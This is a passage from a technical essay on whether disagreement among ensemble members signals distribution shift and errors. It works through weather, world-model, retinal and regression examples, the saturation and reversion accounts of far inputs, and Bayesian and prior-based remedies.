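| Ensemble | Accuracy, familiar to shifted | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree models | 68.2% to 46.7% | 0.834 | 0.668 |
| FT-Transformers | 68.6% to 48.0% | 0.765 | 0.704 |

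Mutual information did clearly better than predictive entropy, the reverse of what Xia and Bouganis found on photographs. The size of the gain suggests that disagreement does not just repeat the members' own uncertainty, since predictive entropy combines the two. Members may be more likely to disagree confidently on weather records than on photographs, but the published scores are not enough to establish why the results differ. The ensemble's top probability was still better for identifying wrong predictions.

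The other two tasks provide no evidence about disagreement, although people sometimes cite them for it. Three translation networks trained mainly on formal English were worse at translating Reddit comments. Their total uncertainty, which does not isolate disagreement, separated the comments from news articles with an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.792 for a single network.

Networks trained on Moscow traffic in dry weather were tested on predicting vehicles' paths in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. The better of two ensembles of five detected the shifted inputs with an AUROC of 0.521, close to guessing, although its average error in position grew by about a quarter. But its score averages the log-likelihoods that the members assign to each path. Values of −1 and −9 have the same average as −5 and −5, so the score doesn't measure how much the members disagree.

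### Changes over time

Few published studies follow ensemble disagreement by month or year. *Drift Happens* (2026) notes that research has mostly compared separate domains and paid little attention to drift over time. The hospital study by Nguyen and colleagues covered successive six-month periods, but it recorded alarms from a single network with a variable last layer, not the level of disagreement among separately trained members.

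The weather data come closest to a test of dates, because Malinin and colleagues retrained their tree models with wider coverage. Some models also saw the missing climates, some the missing dates, and some both. The test records were the same summer records from snowy and polar regions each time. The published temperature errors, squared and subtracted as before, give these estimates, in squared degrees:

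| Training also covered | Variance across members | Ensemble's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.14 | 5.6 |
| The missing climates | 1.76 | 5.1 |
| The missing dates | 0.53 | 4.7 |
| Both | 0.46 | 4.2 |

For the models trained without the new climates or dates, the variance was 0.25 on familiar records and 1.14 on the new ones. Some of this rise occurred because the new regions are harder to predict, since the variance there was above 0.25 even for models trained on all the climates and dates. But on identical inputs, the variance was about 2.5 times as high for the models trained on neither the climates nor the dates as for those trained on both. This is unusually direct evidence that unfamiliarity itself increases disagreement, although the wider training sets were also larger, which may have reduced disagreement a little.

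Dates mattered more than climates. Training on the missing dates removed most of the extra variance. Training on the missing climates, but only in autumn and winter, raised the variance while lowering the error. Perhaps the members had learned how cold regions behave in winter and extended this to summer in different ways. An operator who saw disagreement rise after this kind of retraining might wrongly conclude that the new models were worse.

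Seasons would complicate any monthly record of disagreement. A rise between March and June may only mean that summer inputs are harder for the models. June of the previous year is therefore a better baseline than March, provided the original models were already fixed by then and had not trained on data from that month.

The frequency of each class can also change, which *Drift Happens* calls label shift. For example, an outbreak increases the share of ill patients. This raises average disagreement if the members disagree more about ill patients than about healthy ones, and lowers it if the reverse is true.

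### New actions in a control task

Inputs can also shift because a machine starts to behave differently. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) studied world models, which are networks that predict the results of a sequence of actions so that a planner can try out actions before taking them. The task was to control a simulated running robot called Cheetah.

Five networks with different seeds predicted the robot's situation five steps ahead. When a controller trained for the task chose the actions, the networks tended to disagree more where their errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.678. When the actions were random, the correlation was only 0.027. A further experiment varied the starting situations and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the training behaviour.

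The near-zero correlation means that disagreement did not indicate which forecasts to distrust in the situation where a planner would most need to know. It does not mean that the members agreed. If random actions had raised disagreement from about 2 to about 9 on every forecast, an alarm based on average disagreement would have worked perfectly, even if disagreement ranked the individual forecasts at random.

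Vakalis also found that the predicted outcomes of different actions differed less than the real outcomes did and tended to move towards situations from training. If all members drift towards the same familiar situations, they can agree on a wrong forecast. Vakalis does not claim that this caused the weak correlation, but cites 2026 work by Berger and colleagues in which disagreement fell as physical error grew.

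Two other families of world model did better, with correlations between disagreement and error of 0.776 and 0.417 over a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Mixing the conditions makes the test easier, because the unfamiliar ones may have both higher disagreement and larger errors even if disagreement doesn't rank the errors within either group. Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly in the original family and worsened it slightly in the other two.

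### When only the correct answers change

In all these examples, the inputs changed. *Drift Happens* defines concept drift as a change in the probability of each label given the input, so that identical inputs may have different labels at different times. A short formula shows why disagreement among fixed members misses such a change when the inputs keep their distribution. Let D(x) be the disagreement at input x, by any of the measures, and P(x) how often that input occurs. Then

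average disagreement = Σₓ P(x) D(x)

This formula does not include the correct label. D(x) stays the same because the members do not change, and P(x) stays the same by assumption, so the average can change only by chance from one batch to the next. The same is true of predictive entropy and any other score computed from the outputs alone, however many members the ensemble has.

A changed diagnostic definition is one such case. Band and colleagues counted moderate or worse retinal disease as needing referral. In an invented example, a health service trains five networks on that rule and later decides that mild disease needs referral too. The cameras and the kinds of patients who attend stay the same.

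| Retinal disease | Patients | Ensemble refers | Errors, old definition | Errors, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Mild | 70 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| Moderate or worse | 200 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 80 | 140 |

Under the new definition of who should be referred, the error rate rises from 8% to 14%, and the share of patients needing referral whom the ensemble misses rises from 25% to 43%. The five members still make the same predictions for every photograph, so if they disagreed on 6% of photographs before, they disagree on 6% afterwards. Disagreement would also stay the same if the new definition reduced errors, as it would for an ensemble that already referred most patients with mild disease.

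Solozobov writes that disagreement between models can detect some forms of concept drift. For fixed models, this is possible only if the inputs change too, which does happen in practice. The Alzheimer's system, for example, uses each patient's current diagnosis as an input, so a new definition of dementia would change its inputs at later visits.

Disagreement can also change if one of the models changes. A network retrained under the new definition might refer 65 of the 70 patients with mild disease, and would then disagree with the old ensemble about at least 60 of them. It would need new labels to learn this, because training on the old labels would reproduce the old answers. Solozobov estimates that such retraining is delayed by weeks to months.

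Some monitoring methods therefore use new labels, including an earlier one mentioned by Nguyen and colleagues in which experts periodically provide correct answers while a model is in use. In the retinal example, if the original error rate of 8% is known precisely, grading about 190 randomly chosen photographs under the new definition would be enough to detect the rise to 14% with 80% power.

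## On inputs far from the training data, do members scatter or agree?

Scans from a new hospital still resemble the training data in most respects, but an input far from the training data may not resemble it at all. For example, a hospital model trained on blood glucose in mmol/L might receive it in mg/dL, which makes every value 18 times too large. In the earlier linear model, members scatter more as an input moves further outside the span of the training data. Classifiers may not keep scattering in this way, because they turn their scores into probabilities, which can differ by at most 1.

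Researchers have proposed two accounts of how a single network responds to inputs far from its training data, and these have very different consequences for disagreement between ensemble members. Under the saturation account, the network becomes certain of some class, while under the reversion account, it falls back on the class frequencies of its training data.

### Saturation on magnified inputs

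Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what happens as an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers.

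1. The regions are convex and there are finitely many of them, so the magnified input eventually enters one region and stays there.
2. Inside that region, each class score changes at a constant rate, so the gaps between scores keep growing.
3. The softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, depends exponentially on those gaps. The probability of the class with the fastest-growing score therefore approaches 1.

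Suppose class B's score starts 2 points above class A's, but A gains one point on B for each unit of distance. The probability of A is then 50% at a distance of 2, 95% at 5 and 99.97% at 10.

The proof requires only that no two classes have the same weights in a region, and it covers almost every starting input. The magnification need not be extreme. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident, and the median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

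*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the argument to ensembles. It proves that variance, predictive entropy and mutual information all converge to fixed values as a single coordinate, such as one laboratory value, grows in magnitude. The theorem assumes that every member is a ReLU network and that, in the outermost region, each of its class scores depends on that coordinate. The second assumption can fail where a boundary between classes runs parallel to the coordinate's axis. In one of the paper's examples, it failed at about 6% of the plotted points.

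A fixed level of disagreement need not be a low one. If no two class scores respond equally to the magnified coordinate, each member ends up certain of one class. Member entropy is then zero, and the ensemble's average probability for class k is simply v(k), the share of members that chose it. This gives the limits

mutual information = predictive entropy = −Σₖ v(k) ln v(k)

variance = 1 − Σₖ v(k)²

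| Final votes of five members | Label disagreement | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Four to one | 40% | 0.32 | 0.500 |
| Three to two | 60% | 0.48 | 0.673 |
| All different | 100% | 0.80 | 1.609 |

As an input is magnified, the mutual information of a five-member ensemble approaches either zero or a limit of at least 0.500 nats, so it gives either a strong warning or none.

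### What decides the vote

The theorem does not determine how the votes split. Ulmer and Cinà suspect that the split depends on how much the members differ, and a simple model shows how. Take two classes, and suppose that far from the data each member's score gap in favour of A is roughly u times the distance. The slope u varies between members, with mean μ and standard deviation s. If the slopes follow a bell curve, then

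final share of members voting for A = Φ(μ/s)

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. Distance drops out because magnifying the input stretches the members' common slope and their differences equally.

If μ is twice s, 97.7% of members end up voting for A, and an ensemble of five is unanimous about 89% of the time. If μ is half of s, A gets 69% of the votes, and five members are unanimous 16% of the time. Members therefore tend to agree on magnified inputs when the training data gave them all a similar slope, and to scatter when their slopes depended largely on chance.

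Disagreement can also rise and then fall as the distance t grows, as it does when two members' score gaps in favour of A are 4 − t and 4 − t/2.

| Distance | Probability of A, by member | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 and 0.88 | 0.090 |
| 6 | 0.12 and 0.73 | 0.208 |
| 12 | 0.0003 and 0.12 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.0000001 and 0.002 | 0.001 |

Both members switch from predicting A to predicting B, but at different distances, so they disagree only between those two distances. An alarm based on mutual information would detect the shift at a distance of 6 but miss it at 20, where they agree again.

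Ulmer and Cinà plotted ensemble disagreement on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. An ordinary ensemble's variance was constant across large areas away from the data. An "anchored" ensemble, whose training ties each member to its own random weights, showed fewer such areas. But they plotted mutual information for the anchored ensemble and variance for the ordinary one, so some of the difference may come from the measure.

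### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found almost the opposite in networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. As inputs moved further from the training data, the predictions drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction possible without looking at the input. For an ordinary classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common classes. For a network trained to predict a number by minimising squared error, it is the average label.

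The pattern appeared across eight datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers. Kang and colleagues measured how far new inputs were from the training data by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant.

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how the network processes features. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds constants called biases, and training makes the weights respond mainly to a few directions that matter for the task. A strange input produces features that lie partly outside those directions, so the features shrink from layer to layer and the biases determine more of the output. They found that the biases alone would give an output close to the best constant. They also prove that features can shrink in this way in a simplified network,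 but they do not fully explain when reversion occurs.

The work on reversion did not measure disagreement between members, so the following is an inference. Members of a deep ensemble share their training data and therefore the same class frequencies. If they all revert completely to those frequencies, they give the same probabilities, and mutual information falls to zero while each member's entropy is high.

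This could happen gradually if, for example, two members give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the classes are equally common, and shrinking features reduce both members' score gaps by the same factor.

| Score gaps, relative to the start | Probability of A, by member | Member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.131 |
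| 1/4 | 0.63 and 0.37 | 0.657 | 0.036 |

Predictive entropy stays at its maximum of 0.693 nats throughout. An operator who watched only mutual information would think the inputs were becoming more familiar.

This problem is worse in regression. If networks trained on squared error all revert to the average label, they no longer disagree, and they provide no other measure of uncertainty. A network that also predicts its own variance still indicates uncertainty, because the best constant prediction includes a large variance. Kang and colleagues found that the predicted variance rose as inputs moved further from the training data.

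Disagreement may well rise before it falls as inputs move further from the training data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) observed in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that unfamiliar images produce features that are smaller than usual and in unusual combinations. The unusual combinations allow members to disagree, while the shrinkage pulls their predictions together. As noted earlier, networks trained on CIFAR-10 disagreed far more on the SVHN house numbers than on familiar images, so shrinkage had not cancelled out their differences at that distance.

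Reversion also has exceptions. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits with an adversarial method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. The features grew instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added impulse noise to photographs of faces, setting random pixels to extreme values. The network, which was trained to predict age, predicted higher ages as the noise increased. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, other members would probably have learned the same cue, and they could all agree on a high age for a noisy photograph.

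### When each account applies

The two accounts mostly concern different inputs, so they conflict less than they seem to. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Their measurements on one network trained on MNIST digits include examples of both behaviours.

| Input to the digit network | Average confidence |
|---|---|
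| Handwritten digits | 99.1% |
| Handwritten letters | 82.1% |
| Pictures of clothing | 65.4% |
| Greyscale photographs | 49.2% |
| Noise within the normal pixel range | 46.3% |
| Noise that an algorithm adjusted to raise confidence | 100% |

Confidence fell as the images looked less like digits, as expected under reversion, but it stayed well above the roughly 10% that complete reversion would give. However, multiplying noise images by a median factor of 1.5 was enough to raise confidence to 99.9%. The CIFAR-10 network followed the pattern less closely, with higher average confidence on noise (82.5%) than on photographs of classrooms (73.8%).

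Pearce and colleagues argue that two-dimensional toy datasets have given people the wrong intuition about images. On these datasets, a network becomes more confident the further a point lies from the training data. But the filters of an image network respond strongly only to patterns like those they learned, and most unfamiliar images lack these patterns. Multiplying an input by a large number magnifies its features whatever it contains, so the theorem holds for inputs scaled up in this way but describes unfamiliar images poorly.

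Saturation is therefore a greater concern for laboratory values, sensor readings and financial records, which often have no fixed range. Limiting each value to the range seen in training would catch the glucose error but would not guarantee low confidence. When Hein and colleagues forced their magnified noise images back into the normal pixel range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

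An unfamiliar image can also fool a network without saturation or reversion, by producing the same final features as one of the training classes. Pearce and colleagues found that this overlap caused more of the failures on common image benchmarks than extrapolation did, and that pretrained networks had less overlap. Overlap alone does not determine whether an ensemble's members disagree, because they might place such an image in the same class or in different ones.

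These results also depend on the network design. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their theorem extends to it. Transformers also usually rescale the values inside each layer to a standard size, so magnifying the input doesn't necessarily magnify the features.

### What happened in experiments

In the best-known test of far inputs, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and then showed them notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. Most of their methods made highly confident predictions, with very low predictive entropy, although no digit could be correct. They single out one method as more uncertain, variational inference, which learns a distribution over the network's weights. Their ensemble of ten networks was therefore probably among the confident methods.

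Disagreement was not measured, but mutual information, a standard measure of it, cannot exceed predictive entropy. Low predictive entropy therefore means that members largely agreed on wrong digits.

Results on the other far inputs in that study were more reassuring. Ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 had high predictive entropy on SVHN. For networks that sorted newsgroup posts by topic, most methods had the highest entropy on unrelated text, lower entropy on posts about unfamiliar topics and the lowest on familiar ones. These results don't show whether members scattered or reverted, since either can produce high predictive entropy. But ensembles evidently do not always agree confidently on far inputs, and a result on digits may not carry over to other data.

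In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement directly in a regression task. They trained six networks on 1,200 values of sin(x² + y²) at points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, then had them predict values at points between 2.2 and 4 units away. They sorted the new points by whether someone who knew that the function repeats could work out its value there from the training range. The points where this was possible happened to lie further from the training data.

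| Group of new points | Average distance to nearest training point | Disagreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer follows from the training range | 1.16 | 0.78 | 4.43 |
| Answer does not follow | 0.82 | 0.57 | 4.21 |

Disagreement was about 37% higher in the more distant group, so the members scattered more with distance. But the errors were almost the same in both groups, and very large for a function whose values stay between −1 and 1. Rocha and colleagues put the ratio of disagreement to error at 0.23 and 0.24. An operator would have seen from the members' spread that something was wrong, but the spread greatly understated the errors.

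On another function, 1/r², the ratio was only 0.09. Rocha and colleagues explain that ReLU networks continue in a straight line beyond their data, and that all the members go in much the same direction. Suppose the data end at r = 2, where the function equals 0.25 and has a slope of −0.25. If two members learn slopes of −0.24 and −0.26, they predict −0.23 and −0.27 at r = 4. These predictions differ by 0.04, but the true value is 0.0625, so both are wrong by about 0.3. Farther out, the error and the disagreement both grow, and the error remains much larger.

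Models of atoms show similar failures in practical use. As noted earlier, the spread among members in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* often did not grow as much as the error. *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) reports a different mismatch in an ensemble of 30 networks for silicon. As the volume of three crystal forms changed, the spread varied widely, but the error stayed large and almost constant. Some other arrangements of atoms had a large spread and almost no error.

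Together with the SVHN results, these measurements suggest that members often disagree on inputs far from the training data. They give little support to the idea that disagreement grows as fast as the error. There is little evidence that disagreement rises and then falls with distance, because few studies test the same ensemble on inputs ranging from mildly to extremely shifted.

### Remedies and what they guarantee

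A last-layer Bayesian treatment replaces the fixed weights of a network's final layer with a bell-shaped distribution around them and averages the predictions. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that this keeps confidence below a fixed limit on magnified inputs when there are two classes. For a single feature φ whose weight has mean μ and standard deviation s, the approximate confidence is

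confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)), where z = μφ / √(1 + (π/8) s²φ²)

As φ grows, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so z approaches about 1.6 μ/s. If μ equals s, confidence can't exceed 83%, and if μ is half of s, it can't exceed 69%. But if μ is five times s, the limit is above 99.9%, so the guarantee is useful only when the distribution is wide enough relative to μ.

On noise magnified 100 times, ordinary two-class networks were at least 98.8% confident on average, while the Bayesian versions were between 50.6% and 67.5% confident. The proof does not cover networks with more than two classes, and their results were mixed. On noise magnified 2,000 times, making the network Bayesian lowered average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 99.9% for MNIST. A version that covers all layers, which needs more computation, lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%. Kristiadi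 and colleagues set the width of the distribution partly by its effect on unmagnified noise images, so the test was not entirely independent of the tuning.

A follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), removes the remaining overconfidence. It adds a random function to the network's scores, with a variance that is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The numerator of z still grows in proportion to distance t, but the denominator grows as t^1.5, so z shrinks as 1/√t and is ten times smaller at 100 times the distance. For any number of classes, the class probabilities become equal in the limit, while predictions near the data barely change. If random draws from this model are treated as ensemble members, each becomes certain far from the data but their votes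 split evenly across the K classes, so mutual information rises towards ln K. The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar images within the normal pixel range.

Osband and colleagues proposed randomised prior functions, in which each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network and a random network that stays fixed during training. For a linear model with a suitable random network and random noise added to the labels, the members are exact samples from the Bayesian posterior.

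No such result holds for deep classifiers in general. The sum of two ReLU networks is piecewise linear, so each member still becomes certain as inputs are scaled up. A stronger random network can only make the members' final votes more even. If it doubles s from μ/2 to μ, the chance that all five members agree falls from 89% to 42%.

Hein and colleagues trained networks to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, including noise adjusted to raise the network's confidence. For CIFAR-10, average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, with no loss of accuracy on the original test images. Scaling up an input could still make the network 99.9% confident, but the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. If every member of an ensemble learns to give equal probabilities on noise, the members will agree there, so an operator should monitor predictive entropy rather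 than disagreement.

Kang and colleagues use reversion to make a network abstain on unfamiliar inputs. They trained it to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always giving the same class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network whose predictions revert to these averages abstains, because 0 is the higher reward. Their network abstained more often as inputs became less like the training data, whereas a network trained to predict class probabilities almost never did. The method works only where reversion occurs, so a magnified or adversarial input could still receive a confident answer.
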